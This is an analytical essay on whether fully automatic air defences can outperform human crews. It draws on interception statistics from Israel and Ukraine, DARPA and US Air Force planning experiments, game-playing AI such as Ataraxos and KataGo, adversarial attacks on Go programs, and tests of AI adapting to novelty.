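Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 used far fewer but more powerful weapons, and it failed too. Iran launched more than 300 drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Israel's military said that it and its partners, including the United States, Britain, France and Jordan, had stopped 99% of them. A few ballistic missiles hit an air base but did little damage. The 99% figure somewhat overstates the defence's success, because American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own. The defenders had time to get their aircraft into the air, since Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus and its drones took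 hours to arrive. All three kinds of weapon were also familiar. Because pilots and crews did much of the work, the attack is better evidence that enemy action can be anticipated than that defence can work without people.

Ukraine has the longest record of defending against attacks it expected. It stopped 87% of Russia's long-range drones in September 2025, the month its interception rate for ballistic missiles fell sharply. In March 2026 it stopped 90% of drones and 89% of cruise missiles, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to the US Congress on aid to Ukraine, describes two large attacks in which Ukraine stopped a larger share of drones than of missiles. In late June 2025 it stopped 446 of 447 drones but only one of seven ballistic missiles. On 9 July, 17 of 728 drones and six of 13 missiles got through.

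Some new tactics made hardly any difference. In July 2025 Russia began to send drones and missiles at different altitudes and to circle Kyiv with them before closing in from every side, but not many more of them reached their targets. Existing weapons and procedures still worked, so in practice this was a variant of a listed attack.

New Russian weapons have had mixed results. The Banderol, a small, cheap cruise missile that first appeared in 2025, had become a serious threat to the ports around Odesa by July 2026, but Ukraine stopped more than 80% of them in the first days of August. Russia's switch to jet-powered drones was more effective. The interception rate for all drones fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, which meant 160 additional hits. In October Ukraine reported shooting down 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, so it could clearly stop some of them by then, but outsiders cannot calculate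 the interception rate without launch figures.

The share of attacks that a defence can handle also depends on whether one counts the attacks or weighs them by the damage they could do. Of the 5,237 drones and missiles that Russia launched at civilian targets in July 2026, only 123 (2.3%) were ballistic missiles, which Ukraine was poorly equipped to stop. But drones caused only 28% of the total destruction, and Welsch found that the ballistic missiles that got through carried the greatest destructive power. In the inequality for comparing automatic and staffed defences, *p* should therefore be unlisted attacks' share of the possible damage rather than their share of the number of attacks.

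Successful defence can also raise *p*. Ukrainian military intelligence believes that Russia has shifted production towards ballistic and cruise missiles since the spring of 2026 to exploit the shortage of Patriot interceptors. The effect was slower in Gaza. Five years before Hamas attacked, Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who ran an Israeli military research centre, argued that Iron Dome and the barrier had helped Israel's leaders to tolerate a growing threat, because the rockets did so little harm. Hamas used the time to prepare a different kind of attack.

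### Foreseen, but not prepared for

The surprises in Gaza, in Ukraine and at DARPA could all have been foreseen. Israel had Hamas's plan for five years. A Russian engineering association quoted by RUSI publicly described the Iskander's ability to manoeuvre in 2019, and The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* notes that such reports go back a long way. Missile Matters calls the manoeuvres "neither new nor surprising" and adds that the makers of Patriot's interceptors designed them with this threat in mind. The Marines' use of a box to hide was also predictable, since children hide the same way in hide-and-seek.

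Operation Spider Web is a better candidate for a true surprise. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in cargo trucks. The drones cost about $600 to $1,000 each and took off so close to the bases that they bypassed key parts of Russia's layered air defence. American intelligence believes that Russia lost at least ten strategic bombers. This is almost exactly route C, because the defences faced outwards and the attack began inside. It is unknown whether anyone in Moscow had considered such an attack. Still, its elements were familiar, since small drones had flown over Langley in Virginia night after night a year and a half earlier, and bombers parked in the open are an obvious target.

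Hindsight makes these attacks look easier to anticipate than they were. An intelligence service collects many plans, most of which the enemy never carries out, and after an attack people remember the one that was used. Elcano suggests that Israel may have discounted a warning from Egypt because no attack had followed earlier Egyptian warnings. A fair test would also count the false warnings, but no such count exists for any of these cases. Still, a detailed plan followed by a rehearsal on the actual fence is much stronger evidence than a plan alone.

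Giora Eiland, a retired Israeli general, told Globes that officers pay too much attention to whether an attack is likely. Suppose suspicious noises on a Friday night suggest a 10% chance of one. An officer should also ask how bad the attack would be and how little it would cost to get ready, perhaps by waking the troops at four in the morning and keeping a drone in the air for a few hours. If P is the probability of the attack, D the damage that preparation would prevent and C the cost of preparing, he should act when

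P × D > C

When P is 10%, preparation is worthwhile if the damage it would prevent is more than ten times the burden of preparing, which is easily true if preparing means losing only a few hours of sleep. Software could apply Eiland's rule more reliably than officers do, because embarrassment after nine false alarms would not affect it. But the rule works only for attacks that somebody has listed with a realistic value for D. If the worst attack on the list is a man with a ladder, D will be small and the software will not raise an alert.

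These cases refute the strict anticipation assumption, because important attacks that nobody listed do occur. They count less against the weaker version, since people could have listed most of these attacks in advance using information they already had. But this gives advocates of automatic defence only limited support, because people would have to write the list before the war, and the institutions responsible for it would be the same ones that set aside the Hamas plan.

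### Whether crews coped better

An automatic defence does not have to anticipate everything if a staffed one copes no better with what it misses. Having people in a defence does not guarantee that it will cope. The Gaza border had people watching the monitors and controlling the guns, with officers at headquarters behind them, yet recovery took nearly three days. Russia's airfields had guards and air-defence crews but still lost bombers. However, neither case includes an automatic defence for comparison, and the Gaza division might well have done better with more soldiers and fewer cameras.

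A Patriot crew can do almost nothing in the last seconds against a swerving Iskander. People help between attacks by studying the misses and moving the batteries, which they could still do if the defence were fully automatic. The supply of interceptors also depends on people, and changing their role in firing decisions would not have filled Ukraine's launchers in November 2026. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve described the same combination in its report on the spring of that year: high interception rates for drones and cruise missiles, but too few munitions to use against ballistic missiles.

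A human sentry would have had the clearest advantage in the DARPA test. The official who described it to Scharre recalled that you could hear the Marines under the box giggling the whole time. A sentry would have heard them too. Even a deaf sentry would have been suspicious of a moving box or a stranger doing somersaults, without having seen either before.

At the Gaza border, people had a similar chance in the first minutes, when one camera after another stopped working. An experienced officer might have treated that as the start of an attack, whatever had caused it. A programmer could write the same rule in a line or two, calling out every available unit if many cameras failed at once. But according to Avner Barnea, a former officer in Israel's security service, nobody had imagined that the enemy could disable the whole observation system.

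## Does machine calculation beat human intuition?

An officer who treats a row of dead cameras as the start of an attack, before working out why they failed, is using intuition. Psychologists who study experts use the word for a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning, because the situation resembles others the expert has met. Gary Klein, who interviewed fire commanders, described a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

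In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, described when to trust an expert's intuition. The same signs must usually mean the same thing, and the expert must have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable, because people also feel confident where there is no pattern to learn.

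A gun crew near Kyiv meets both conditions reasonably well, since it shoots at similar drones night after night and sees within seconds whether it has missed. A commander judging whether a raid is a feint meets neither, because he may face only a few feints in his career, each enemy will disguise them differently, and he may never learn whether he guessed right.

Machines that learn need the same two conditions, but a program can fight more simulated battles in a week than a general could fight in a lifetime. The value of that practice depends on how accurate the simulator is. A board game's simulator is perfect because it runs the game's actual rules, so games show what machine calculation can do under the best conditions.

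### Hidden pieces and bluffing

Chess and Go are poor models of war in one respect, because both players see everything. Stratego is closer to war because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns an enemy piece's rank only when two pieces fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and an earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars without surpassing the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

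Niemeijer had a good chance to find a weakness. The games were spread over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare. He earned extra money for each win or draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to his play. He had also been the top-ranked player for more than 600 weeks in a game with fixed rules and quick results, which are about the best conditions for intuition.

Two other programs have beaten the strongest players of games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent trained for an online game in which two growing armies hunt for each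 other's base.

| Program and game | What a player cannot see | Pace | Result against the strongest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Ranks of the enemy's pieces | 20 games over three weeks | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Squares his pieces cannot reach | Three minutes each, plus two seconds a move | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Generals.io agent | Anything more than one square from his territory | Half a second a turn | 189 wins, 67 losses; 32 wins, 18 losses |

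The Stratego match is the best evidence about judgement, because speed may explain part of the machine's advantage in the other two games. A person who has to choose a move every half-second may lose partly because they have too little time to think.

One of the two strongest human players of Generals.io still won 26% of his games against the agent. The agent is clearly the better player, because a win and a loss count equally in a game. But in military defence, three nights without losses do not make up for losing a city on the fourth.

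Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned by self-play, in which a neural network plays against a copy of itself. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Its moves are random at first, and training then makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

With hidden information, this procedure can keep cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a network favours rock, its copy learns to play paper, which makes scissors attractive, and then rock again. Sokota and colleagues damp the cycle with regularisation, which keeps the network from committing too heavily to one choice. They begin with strong regularisation and large changes to the network, then reduce both together.

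Ataraxos has a second network that predicts the ranks of hidden pieces. It learns from recorded self-play games, in which the true rank of every piece is known. Before each move, the program uses these predictions to sample arrangements that fit the game so far, with more likely ones appearing more often, and plays out each candidate move under each arrangement.

Suppose an unknown piece is weak in 70% of the sampled arrangements and strong in the other 30%. Attacking it wins the game 80% of the time if it is weak and 20% of the time if it is strong, so the chance of winning after an attack is

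0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

If waiting wins 55% of the time, attacking looks better. But an opponent who knows that the program always attacks here will put strong pieces there more often, and once more than about 42% of the pieces there are strong, waiting is better. The program therefore uses its estimates to adjust its move probabilities slightly, for this decision only, and draws its move from the adjusted probabilities rather than always playing the move with the highest estimate. Bluffing comes from the same arithmetic, which determines how often to advance with a weak piece and requires no insight into the opponent's character.

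Obscuro relies on search alone. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random. From these it builds a tree of possible continuations and calculates an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing only his own. It extends the tree and recalculates repeatedly until the time limit. An ordinary chess engine estimates how good the resulting positions are. Zhang and Sandholm expect that neither the complete list nor the chess engine would work directly in much more complex games.

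The Generals.io agent seems to have learned something like a hunch. Straka and colleagues examined one attention head, a component that gives some parts of the board more weight than others. After first contact, but before the agent had found the enemy base, the head gave most weight to the patch containing the base on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Nobody had programmed it to look for the base. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the agent's moves depend on this head.

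### Predicting insurgents in a simulated city

Games with simple pieces leave out most of what soldiers do, so experiments with military simulations are more relevant. In 2005 DARPA tested a program called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which predicted what enemy fighters in a city would do over the next 30 minutes and recommended countermoves. DARPA compared RAID with a staff of four experienced people (Ownby and Kott, *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, 2006).

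The same commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID and once with the staff. DARPA separated the two battles by several days and varied their order so that practice from the first would not skew the comparison. He had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 insurgent teams. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents, and they could not tell whether software or people were advising the other side.

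The commander scored higher with RAID than with the advice of four experts in 11 of 18 pairs, and the average score with RAID was also higher. Tossing a coin 18 times gives 11 or more heads about 24% of the time, so the count of wins alone does not show that RAID was better. The results support the more modest conclusion that a program could replace the four experts' advice in this task.

The task was also easier than a real battle. Both sides knew the position and strength of every unit, though DARPA planned to restrict this information severely in later phases. The simulation stopped every 15 minutes for new predictions. A person commanded in every battle, so the experiment compared two kinds of advice and did not test a fully automatic defence.

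### Air Force planners and software

Twenty years later, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, DASH-2, people and software had to match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times the rate.

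Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who reported the figures, described subtle errors such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to write their programs. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts may be right, because people's plans contain errors too.

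Henley adds that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to check 6,000 solutions. If 70% were valid, the rate she gives for one tool before a possible correction, 1,800 would be invalid. A staffed headquarters might look at only the best five, but a fully automatic defence would have to choose one by itself, so the quality of its first choice matters far more than the number of alternatives.

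The most striking comparison comes from DASH-3, in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, in an experiment meant to advance its own programme. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is. If six tools each had a true success rate of 80% and produced 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 89% on average. Such luck cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it is a reason to expect the best tool to score below 97% next time.

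The conditions were also hard for the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that most participants had trained for air operations, but some problems involved electronic signals or a disabled ship adrift at sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, whereas "the computer does not forget", said Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. They also worked under deliberate time pressure and without the classified networks they normally use.

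This makes DASH-3 a poor test of expert intuition, because the organisers had removed the familiar surroundings that intuition depends on. It may still be a fair test of what happens in a surprise attack, when people are also rushed and outside their training. But the winning tool's developers had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. An automatic defence will have no such team to prepare the data if a new kind of attack arrives at night.

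Producing courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for making an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

The most useful comparison for fully automatic defence would be between software alone and people using the same software. The published DASH-3 figures compare software with unaided people, and the final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared unaided people with people using software. Neither result gives A_L − S_L in the earlier inequality, because a staffed defence would have the tools too. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If she is right, a planner with two spare minutes might improve them, though the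 experiment did not measure by how much. Henley (2026) describes a later sprint in the series in which a military crew again worked alongside software developers.

### Weak players who beat a strong Go program

Average results can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

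The attackers were bad at Go and lost even to amateurs. They led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. More calculation helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions before each move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three ways of removing the weakness. First, they added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. Second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

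| Defence | Result against attacks already known | Freshly trained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the known attack | No losses to the original attacker | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent of games lost | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% of games lost to the original attacker | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people could deal with about as easily as the original. A different kind of attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but an attacker that kept training after the defender had stopped could still win, often with a small fraction of the defender's computing power.

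Longer calculation protected the program against some attackers. One of them beat the defender from the nine-round scheme 81% of the time when the defender examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% of the time when it examined 4,096. But the argument for automatic defence is strongest when there are only seconds to decide, and a program with so little time may have to act on the shallow search that is easiest to exploit.

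These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and both programs and defences have changed since. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a design combining two types of network was much less vulnerable to the original ring attack, which had succeeded about 70% of the time on average against the older design. But resisting an existing attacker is easier than resisting a new one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a broader experiment with learning agents that tested 432 attackers against each of six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence, about 22 attackers, were mostly different from the strongest against another. A defence that resists the attacks that beat other defences may therefore still have its own weaknesses.

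Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo without setting out to trick it. He won two games to one in July 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game he used a long opening sequence to fill much of the board early, which left the program less room to catch up.

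Shin needed the handicap, so the match isn't evidence that human judgement in Go is better than KataGo's. But a weaker decision-maker can win by starting ahead and simplifying the contest, as he did. Likewise, a defender with an ordinary crew but more interceptors and well-placed radars might do better than a poorly equipped one with excellent software.

A missile defence may be harder to attack than KataGo was. Researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, whereas an enemy would have to steal or capture the defence software, or learn from real raids. Secrecy therefore offers real but incomplete protection. The program with the different type of network lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an enemy who tried 40 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

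Nobody can tell from Niemeijer's 20 games whether Ataraxos has a comparable flaw. KataGo also looked unbeatable until someone trained a program to look for its weaknesses, and one later attacking program needed about 500 days of graphics-processor time to become effective. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes such flaws, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. They suggest that training that aims for an equilibrium, as an earlier Stratego program's did, might discover such attacks and remove the weakness. If so, Ataraxos may be sturdier than KataGo, but only a determined attempt to break it would show this.

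KataGo's flaws are a better reason to keep people in a defence than any claim that people are wiser. Any competent player watching the board could have seen that KataGo's ring of stones was about to be captured. People who usually judge worse than the machine can still be useful if they make different mistakes, have time to intervene, and seldom overrule the machine when it is right.

### From a board to a battle

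The game results show that machines can cope with hidden forces and bluff, and do so better than the best people when the rules are fixed. This refutes one old objection to automatic defence. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Parts of a defence meet this condition, because engineers can measure how fast an interceptor flies and how often it hits a given kind of missile, then let a program practise allocating interceptors in millions of simulated raids. For confirmed missiles of a known kind, both the strict and weaker versions of the calculation assumption are probably true, because no crew could compare so many ways of allocating interceptors in the time available.

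A simulator's accuracy is much harder to establish when the simulator has to include the enemy. Straka and colleagues checked their game simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the original game on every square at every turn. An army can't run the same check on a battle simulator because it has no comparable set of records of fighting its next enemy.

A small error in the simulator can lead to a bad decision even when the calculation is good. Suppose ten warheads and ten decoys are approaching, and the defence has ten interceptors. If it fires early, it cannot tell warheads from decoys, so about five interceptors go to warheads. Each has an 80% chance of hitting, so the defence stops about four warheads. If it waits for a better radar picture, each interceptor's chance of hitting drops to 70%. But in the simulator, 95% of the interceptors then go to warheads and the defence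 stops between six and seven, so the program learns to wait.

The enemy then brings better decoys, and late radar can no longer pick out the warheads any better than guessing. Only five interceptors go to warheads, and the defence stops 3.5 warheads on average, fewer than if it had fired at once. Waiting is better only while at least 57% of the late shots go to warheads. The program calculated correctly, but from the simulator's outdated figure of 95%. A crew trained in the same simulator would probably wait too. People would do better only if they had seen the new decoys before, or noticed the first misses and changed the plan in time.

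A game also has an agreed score. Self-play works because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and training can trace that result back to the moves. After a real raid, staff officers may argue for weeks over whether saving the power station was worth leaving the port uncovered. The owners can choose a score in advance, but events may make it out of date, as the 50,000 refugees did to the list of priorities in the earlier example.

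The evidence is weakest for judging what the enemy intends. Ataraxos infers hidden pieces well because it has seen the answer in every practice game, and its opponent has exactly 40 pieces whose powers never change. A program that must decide whether unexplained drones are spying, testing the defences or starting an attack has few past cases with known answers. An officer has few too, so there is no good reason to assume his intuition is reliable there. But he may know things that nobody entered into the program, such as a holiday on the enemy's side or a rumour from a neighbouring base, and he can phone someone to ask.

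## Do new options matter, and can machines find them?

An officer who phones a neighbouring base may learn that something strange is happening, but he still has to think of a way to stop it. Improvisation saves a defence only if some unprepared response would work, and if the defence notices that it needs one and finds it in time. Let *h* be the share of unlisted attacks that the equipment at hand could stop in some way nobody has prepared. Let *n* be the chance of noticing that such an attack is under way, and *m* the chance of then finding the response in time. The share of unlisted attacks that improvisation stops is

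h × n × m

In an invented example, *h* is 40%. A crew notices 70% of the time and finds a response in half of those cases, so it stops 14% of unlisted attacks by improvising. A machine that notices half the time and finds a response in 30% of those cases stops 6%. This eight-percentage-point difference adds to S_U − A_U, the staffed defence's advantage against unlisted attacks. If the machine found a response in 90% of the cases it noticed, it would stop 18%, more than the crew, even though it still noticed less often. Neither could stop more than 40%, and *h* may be close to zero when the launchers are empty.

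### How often a new option decides the outcome

Attackers and defenders both gain from invention, but an attacker can spend years developing and rehearsing a new method and then choose when to use it, as Hamas did before it broke through the Gaza barrier. The method has to work only once, and the defender must respond with whatever is available that day. However, a new method loses much of its value once the defender has seen it, and existing responses sometimes work against it even the first time.

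Famous surprises are a poor guide to how often new options matter, because people write about them precisely because they are surprising. Suppose new options decide 20 of 1,000 engagements, and historians write one book on each of 15 of those 20 but on only 20 of the other 980. Someone who read all 35 books would think that new options decide 43% of engagements, when the true figure is 2%. Failed improvisations are also easy to miss. If a crew tries something clever and dies, the staff may record only that another missile got through. A fair estimate would need a sample of engagements chosen without knowing how they ended. Even 2% would be a lot if it included the battles that decide wars.

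### Unarmed attacks off Samar

On the morning of 25 October 1944, a Japanese fleet surprised a small American force off the Philippine island of Samar. Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita had four battleships, eight cruisers and eleven destroyers. Rear Admiral Clifton Sprague had six slow, unarmoured escort carriers and seven small warships to protect them. His aircraft were there to support troops ashore and hunt submarines, and few carried anything that could sink a battleship. A much stronger American fleet under Admiral William Halsey had been nearby, but he had taken it north during the night to chase Japanese carriers sent as bait.

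Sprague began with standard responses. He headed for a rain squall, ordered his ships to make smoke, launched his aircraft and sent the destroyers to attack with torpedoes. The pilots soon used up their bombs and ammunition, but some kept diving at the Japanese ships. A captain who sees an aircraft lining up for an attack cannot tell whether it is armed, so he has to turn away or risk his ship.

These dry runs slowed the chase. The carriers could make about 17 knots and the battleship Yamato 27, so Yamato gained ten nautical miles on them every hour. If a dry run made it steer at right angles to its course for two minutes, it lost 0.9 nautical miles of progress and needed more than five minutes to make up the distance. A dozen such turns would have delayed it by about an hour.

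Kurita broke off after a little over two hours, when he could probably have destroyed most of the remaining American ships. His guns had sunk one carrier and three escorts, and he had lost three heavy cruisers. Historians still disagree about why he left. He thought he was fighting large fleet carriers, and his own ships had become scattered. Torpedoes and bombs used in the ordinary way did most of the damage to his ships. The dry runs added to the delay and confusion, but nobody can show that Sprague's force would have been lost without them.

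Planning software that ranked possible attacks by expected damage would have scored an unarmed aircraft at zero and sent it home. A program trained by self-play might well have discovered dry runs, because they work like bluffing with a weak piece in Stratego. But it would have needed a simulator where captains dodge based only on what they can see. If the simulated captains knew what each aircraft was carrying, a natural shortcut for a programmer, the dry runs would have achieved nothing and the program would have learned not to make them.

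The battle is also mixed evidence for human judgement. People improvised well at Samar, but they had to improvise because someone else had fallen for a decoy.

### Noticing that something has changed

In 2019 DARPA invited proposals for a research programme called SAIL-ON, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. DARPA wanted AI systems that act sensibly in new situations, an ability it considered essential for military use. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) explains that the programme defined such situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" in the system's model of the world outside it. Whether a situation is new therefore depends on the system. For example, a swerving missile is new to a program that assumes missiles coast, even if the enemy has been flying it for years.

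*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight levels into which a working group sorted novelties. The air-defence examples here are invented.

| Level | What is new | Example in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | A balloon with the radar echo of a warhead |
| Agents | Things that act with a purpose | A second country's aircraft join the raid |
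| Actions | What others do | A drone lands, waits an hour and takes off again |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Launch sites appear inside the defended area |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | Drones pass targets to one another in flight |
| Rules | Limits that apply to everything | Satellite navigation fails for both sides |
| Goals | What others want | The raid aims to empty the magazines, not to hit the city |
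| Events | Changes that nobody caused on purpose | A solar storm disrupts the radars |

In the raid meant to use up the defence's ammunition, the defence could respond correctly to every drone and still lose. Its sensors would detect nothing unusual, because only the purpose of the raid had changed.

One of SAIL-ON's tests used the board game Monopoly. Players buy streets and charge rent to anyone who lands on them, and must own every street of one colour before building houses there. The evaluators changed the game without telling the teams what would change, and the programs had to adapt as they played, with no break for retraining. Some changes matter much more than others that look almost the same. Turning both dark blue streets lime green changes nothing important, but if only Boardwalk turns lime green, it becomes its own colour group and its owner can build on it at once.

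*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that did best on most measures. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three simple programmed opponents. At some point the evaluators introduced one change and kept it for the remaining games. The changes fell into three categories, each with easy, medium and hard versions. An attribute change alters a property of something familiar, such as a rent. A class change adds a new kind of thing, such as a type of building or an action. A representation change rearranges what is already there, for example by moving streets around the board.

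| Change | Trials in which the program correctly detected it | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

An evenly matched program would win 25% of four-player games, so the hard class changes removed nearly all of this program's advantage. Another team's program won 43% of games under the same kind of change. The evaluators kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the drop.

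Detecting a change and coping with it were partly separate abilities. The program detected only 32% of the hard representation changes and still won 82% of its games, but it won just 29% after hard class changes, which it detected nearly half the time. Its design may explain the difference. On each turn it looked one move ahead and scored the result with a formula that used the current rents, the layout of the board and the odds of landing on each street. If streets had moved, the formula could use the new layout, but it probably had no way to account for a new type of building or action. The opponents followed fixed strategies, so some changes may also have hurt them more than the program.

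The product *h* × *n* × *m* therefore gives too much weight to noticing in some cases. A fire-control program that measures each drone's speed can aim at a faster one without classifying it as new. But if a drone lands on a roof and waits, software with no category for a waiting drone may delete the track, even if it has labelled the event unusual.

These results are now dated, as are those of Gamage, Pinto and colleagues' (2023) *NovPhy*. *NovPhy* changed the physics of the video game Angry Birds in eight ways and found that people adapted better and faster than any of the programs. Much has happened since then, most of it in 2026.

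### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026 ARC Prize (2026), a group that designs tests of general intelligence, released a set of turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3. Players aren't given instructions, rules or a goal, and have to work out what counts as winning. Human test subjects could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored 0.26%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, models released that spring tended to decide too early what they were looking at. They mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout or Pong because something on the screen looked similar, and then wasted moves on the wrong rules. Officers make a similar mistake when they see a new attack on radar and take it for one they already know.

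By September the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%. In one test run, the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes on how each game worked and used them to plan its moves. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100%, and ARC Prize's results list Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%.

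AI can therefore solve problems it has not seen before. But the same GPT-6 model scored only 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, compared with 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A defence built on such a model would depend heavily on what the system retained from minute to minute, including after a hit on one of its computers.

Smaller models are also far behind. In October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small all scored under 6%. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same is true of successes. A turret with a small computer on board gains little from a model in a data centre unless the link between them survives the attack.

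The games also leave out much of what makes surprise dangerous. The board stays still while the player thinks, the same action always has the same effect, and no opponent changes the rules in response. A player can press a button to see what happens, but a missile battery uses up an interceptor with every such experiment. The player also knows from the first move that the game is unfamiliar, so a model that learns new games perfectly could still be slow to detect a change in a familiar one. The Monopoly trials were closer to an attack that begins like earlier ones, because the change came in the middle of a game the program already played well.

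### Invention and the ability to check

Machines have been inventing good moves in games for a decade. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, from 2016. The program AlphaGo was playing Go against the champion Lee Sedol, and it made the 37th move of the game on the fifth line from the edge, where players learn never to make that kind of move. Some professionals thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A year later the program Libratus beat leading poker players, partly with bets far larger than experts thought sensible. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, as millions of small discoveries, each building on the last.

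Stronger evidence came from mathematics in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used known tools that mathematicians had not applied to the problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. In October OpenAI published hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones researchers had been using (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

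Defenders rarely need a new branch of mathematics. The pilots off Samar used familiar aircraft in an unfamiliar way, which is more like the result from May. Matchett Wood's remark also applies, because a program that lacks its owners' beliefs about the enemy might evaluate an attack they have dismissed.

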